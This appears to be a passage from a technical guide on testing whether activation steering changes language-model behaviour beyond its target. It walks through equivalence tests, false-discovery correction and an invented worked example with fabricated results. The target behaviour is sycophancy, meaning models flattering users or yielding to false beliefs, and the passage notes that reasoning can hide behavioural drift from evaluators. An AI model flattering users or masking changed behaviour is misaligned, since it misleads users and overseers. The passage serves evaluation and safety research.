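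A further concern is that the axis can differ between languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed it in 31 languages for Qwen3-32B. The cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. Two separate computations for Swahili agreed at 0.89, so random variation is unlikely to explain the difference.

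Yoo and colleagues then compared the model's average normal state in each language with the minimum that Lu and colleagues had set using English. Only English was above that minimum. In the other 30 languages, capping would change the model's normal state, generally more in languages with less text on the web. Yoo and colleagues measured activations but did not generate replies with capping, so its effect on replies in those languages is unknown.

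## Deciding that nothing else changed: a worked test

An engineer who limits side effects, by whatever method, still has to decide whether the steered model behaves as before in the ways that matter. Researchers usually design tests to detect changes. Showing that a change is absent, or too small to matter, takes a different kind of test and usually more data.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

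Suppose an engineer scores how warmly a model answers 20 upset users, on a scale from 1 to 4, with and without steering. Warmth falls by 0.15 on average with steering, and the changes on individual prompts have a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of the average is 0.5/√20, or about 0.11, so p is about 0.2 and the difference is not significant. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.38 to +0.08, so the data are compatible with both no change and a loss of more than a third of a point. If steering really lowered warmth by 0.1, a test this small would miss it about six times in seven.

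Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, considered this misreading a far greater problem in medicine than the opposite mistake of treating a significant but trivial effect as important. It is common elsewhere too. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", almost all of which relied on a nonsignificant result.

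### The equivalence test

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The engineer first chooses a margin δ, the largest change they would tolerate, then assumes that the true change is at least that large and tries to reject the assumption. The standard version comes from drug regulation, where a manufacturer has to show that the body absorbs a generic drug about as well as the original. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, splits the problem in two. One test tries to rule out a change of −δ or lower, and the other a change of +δ or higher. If D is the average change and SE its standard error, a large sample passes at the 5% level when

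(D + δ)/SE ≥ 1.645 and (D − δ)/SE ≤ −1.645

This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely between −δ and +δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two one-sided tests allows a 5% error rate.

The older practice was to accept a nonsignificant difference as evidence of equivalence if the study had an estimated 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ. Schuirmann showed that under this rule a more precise study can fail where a less precise one passes. With a margin δ of 20 units and a measured difference of 10, a study with a standard error of 6 passed, but one with a standard error of 2 failed because the difference was significant. Under the two one-sided tests, the first study fails and the second passes.

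A change can also be real but small enough to tolerate. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, found a significant difference between the languages for four models. The differences were at most 4.8 percentage points, and all passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points.

For paired scores whose changes have a standard deviation of σ, the number of prompts needed is about

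n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (σ/δ)²

where 1.645 comes from the 5% error rate and 1.282 from asking for 80% power, an 80% chance of passing if nothing changed. With σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this gives about 215 prompts. Halving the margin to 0.05 would take four times as many. The formula also assumes that the true change is exactly zero. If it is 0.05, which is well within the margin, 215 prompts would give only about a 43% chance of passing.

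### A plan written in advance

The vector, the test and all the data in this example are invented. An engineer has built a vector to make a chat model less sycophantic. Before running the final test, they write down what would count as success, as Pres and colleagues recommend. On prompts where a user defends a false belief or shows off weak work, the average sycophancy score must fall by at least 0.4 on a four-point scale.

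They then list 66 untargeted behaviors, as many as each vector had in the study by Ong and colleagues, and choose six to protect:

- accepting a valid correction
- following requests about style
- warmth toward upset users
- hedging when the evidence is uncertain
- answering harmless requests that sound harmful
- refusing harmful requests inside a jailbreak

The first two are on the list because they closely resemble sycophancy, except that going along with the user is right in those cases. The engineer also notes that less praise for weak work is part of the intended effect, so that nobody later counts it as a side effect.

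Setting the margins requires a judgment about harm, which Schuirmann leaves to experts in the subject rather than the statistician. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because that is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores, and also reports results for wider margins. Lakens suggests that researchers without a better basis use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. That is a poor rule for safety, because a smaller test can detect only larger effects and would therefore get a wider margin.

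The engineer sets the limit at 0.1 points, which is how much the average score changes if one reply in ten moves by one level. For jailbreak refusal, only a drop matters, so the engineer sets no limit on increases. Because an average can hide rare failures, the engineer also plans to count harmful answers to plain harmful requests separately.

We can claim that nothing else changed only if all six protected behaviors pass. The claim needs no correction for multiple tests, because a behavior that changed by more than its margin has at most a 5% chance of passing. But a vector with no side effects may still fail. If each test has 80% power and the tests are independent, such a vector passes all six only 26% of the time. With 400 prompts per behavior, each test has about 98% power, and the chance of passing all six rises to 89%.

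### Collecting and scoring the replies

The engineer uses a set of tuning prompts to choose the layer and strength, and sets the final prompts aside without looking at them. They also pick 20 of the 66 behaviors at random and do not score them until the end. Accepting valid corrections happens to be one of the 20.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, took a similar precaution in a study of fine-tuning. Kaplan tested seven dimensions of alignment in a first run, kept the two with the clearest shifts for the main experiment, and wrote new questions for them because the old ones had influenced the choice. In the first run, the overall score did not change even though those two dimensions did, which is a reason not to rely on a single overall score.

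Both versions of the model answer the same prompts, and the engineer analyzes the change on each prompt. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 0.7 in both versions and a correlation of 0.75. The standard deviation of the changes is then

√(0.7² + 0.7² − 2 × 0.75 × 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 0.5

Ignoring the pairing would mean using four times as many prompts for the same precision.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, also calculates how much sampling several answers per question helps. In an example with right-or-wrong answers, four samples per question halve the variance of the average score. No number of samples can remove more than two thirds of the single-sample variance, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. The engineer samples four replies per prompt and averages their scores.

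Counting related prompts as independent makes a result look more precise than it is. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. If the engineer writes 400 prompts by rewording 50 requests eight times each, they should treat each group of eight as one unit.

People and a judge model score the replies without knowing which are steered. The engineer also builds 39 control vectors from shuffled labels, scales them to the same length as the steering vector, applies them at the same layer, and has the resulting replies scored in the same way. A plain instruction not to flatter the user serves as a positive control.

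Two further checks, adapted from Kaplan, test the measurement itself. In the first, a null test, the engineer compares two separate samples from the unsteered model, which should differ only by noise. In the second, the engineer introduces a change of known size. Kaplan did this by fine-tuning models on medical advice and varying the share of it that was harmful. For steering, the engineer can replace one reply in ten with a reply written under an instruction never to concede a point. If that instruction lowers the score for accepting corrections by 1.5 points, the average should fall by 0.15, and the test should detect the drop.

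If the model can reason before it answers, the engineer should run every test both with reasoning on and with it off. One of Kaplan's models gave normal-looking answers with reasoning on, even after training on data that was three quarters harmful, but with reasoning off its behavior worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. Kaplan changed the model's weights instead of steering it, but reasoning could hide a side effect of steering in the same way.

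### Sixty-six tests at once

If the engineer tests 66 behaviors at the 5% level and none has changed, about three will still look significant (66 × 0.05 = 3.3). The Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it misses many real changes.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, instead limit the expected share of false alarms among flagged results. Their procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank i at which the p-value is no more than i × 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests. It then flags that result and every result with a smaller p-value. In their example, a trial of heart attack treatments with 15 comparisons, nine p-values were below 0.05. Bonferroni kept three, and their procedure kept four, including the fall in deaths.

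In the invented test, eight of the 66 p-values are below 0.05. The table shows the smallest five.

| Rank | Behavior | p-value | Limit | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accepting valid corrections | below 0.0001 | 0.0008 | Yes |
| 2 | Warmth toward upset users | 0.0004 | 0.0015 | Yes |
| 3 | Volunteering criticism | 0.0024 | 0.0023 | Yes |
| 4 | Humor | 0.0028 | 0.0030 | Yes |
| 5 | Giving examples | 0.011 | 0.0038 | No |

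The p-value for volunteering criticism is slightly above its limit, but the procedure still flags it because the p-value for humor, one rank lower, is within its limit. A Bonferroni correction would have flagged only the first two. The 5% guarantee is approximate here because the original proof assumes independent tests, and many of these scores come from the same replies.

The correction has to cover every comparison the engineer ran. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies it to all comparisons, not just those a user might want to report. Because the correction requires stronger evidence before calling something a side effect, it does not show that the 62 behaviors it did not flag were unchanged. The engineer uses it to search for changes and relies on equivalence tests for the six protected behaviors.

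### Reading the results

These are the invented results for the final prompts.

| Measure | Limit set in advance | Change | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Fall of at least 0.4 | −0.62 | −0.69 to −0.55 | Pass |
| Sycophancy, strongest of 39 control vectors | Smaller fall than the real vector | −0.31 | – | Pass |
| Knowledge and math (2,000 questions) | ±2 points | −0.4 points | −1.3 to +0.5 | Pass |
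| Following style requests | ±0.1 | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.03 | Pass |
| Warmth toward upset users | ±0.1 | −0.05 | −0.07 to −0.03 | Pass |
| Hedging | ±0.1 | +0.02 | −0.02 to +0.06 | Pass |
| Answering harmless requests that sound harmful | ±0.1 | −0.03 | −0.07 to +0.01 | Pass |
| Refusing harmful requests inside a jailbreak | Fall of less than 0.1 | +0.03 | −0.01 to +0.07 | Pass |
| Accepting valid corrections | ±0.1 | −0.24 | −0.28 to −0.20 | Fail |
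| Harmful answers to 300 plain harmful requests | At most 1% | None | Up to 1% | Pass |

The vector beats all 39 controls, so p = 1/40 = 0.025. The test of general ability has enough questions to be informative. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) used the same 2-point margin on 1,037 questions from a law school admission test, but ran no equivalence test on the official exam because 77 questions were too few. Warmth fell, as the screen showed, but by less than the engineer had decided to tolerate.

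Seeing no harmful answers in 300 trials does not rule out a true rate of about 1%. If the true rate is r and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − r)³⁰⁰, which is still 5% when r is about 1%. In general, none in n trials is compatible with a rate of up to about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) applied this rule to reports of keyhole surgery in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured major blood vessel. Depending on the report, the true rate could have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. The engineer would need about 3,000 harmful requests without a failure to bring the limit down to 1 in 1,000.

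The failure on valid corrections is clear because the whole interval lies beyond the limit. An interval from −0.12 to −0.04 would also have failed, but the change might still have been tolerable. None of the 39 control vectors lowered the valid-corrections score by more than 0.09, so general disruption is a poor explanation. The instruction not to flatter reduced sycophancy by 0.45 and acceptance of corrections by only 0.02, so a model can become less sycophantic without becoming much less willing to accept valid corrections.

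The engineer rechecks the examples used to build the vector and finds that the user was wrong in every one. The vector may therefore encode disagreeing with the user as much as resisting flattery. This also casts some doubt on the main result, since a model that disagrees with everyone would score low on sycophancy too.

The engineer can say that, in this model and at this strength, the vector lowers sycophancy scores by more than the controls do, and that ability and five protected behaviors stayed within the stated limits. They cannot conclude that the vector changed only sycophancy. The claim also applies only to single replies in chat. Pinto found that a strength calibrated on such replies does not carry over to agents.

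Lowering the steering strength would not fix this vector. If both effects are proportional to strength, a quarter of the strength would reduce the loss on corrections to 0.06, but sycophancy would fall by only about 0.16. Widening the margin after seeing the result would defeat the purpose of setting one. A more promising fix is to add examples in which the user is right and build a new vector. The engineer would need to test it on a new set of final prompts, having already seen the results on the old ones.

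### Behaviors nobody listed

The 20 behaviors that the engineer set aside give some indication of how behaviors not on the list may have changed. Three of those 20 were flagged as changed (15%), compared with one of the 46 that the engineer could see while tuning (2%). Chance alone would produce a split at least this lopsided about 8% of the time, so the evidence is only suggestive. But nobody tuned the vector to preserve the set-aside behaviors or the unlisted ones, so 15% is a more sensible guess than 2% for the unlisted ones.

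Even if none of the 20 behaviors had changed, up to 14% of similar ones could have. The list is also not a random sample of everything a model does.

Open-ended auditing can supplement the list. Besides comparing pairs of replies blind, people or AI agents can talk to both versions of the model and follow up an odd reply over several turns. AI agents can hold thousands of conversations but may overlook the same things as the judge model. People are slower but may notice different things. Each suspected difference needs testing on new prompts, because an auditor who examines enough replies will find some differences that are just noise.

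An audit that finds nothing, like a nonsignificant result, may have missed a real change. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking of any report of zero harms how thorough the methods of detection were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long. The engineer can test how thorough an audit is by planting changes. For example, they could prepare ten copies of the model, each with one hidden instruction that alters a single behavior, and see how many the auditors find. If the auditors find seven, they probably miss a substantial share of changes like these. Ten copies give only a rough estimate, since the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The rate may also be lower for side effects subtler than the planted ones.
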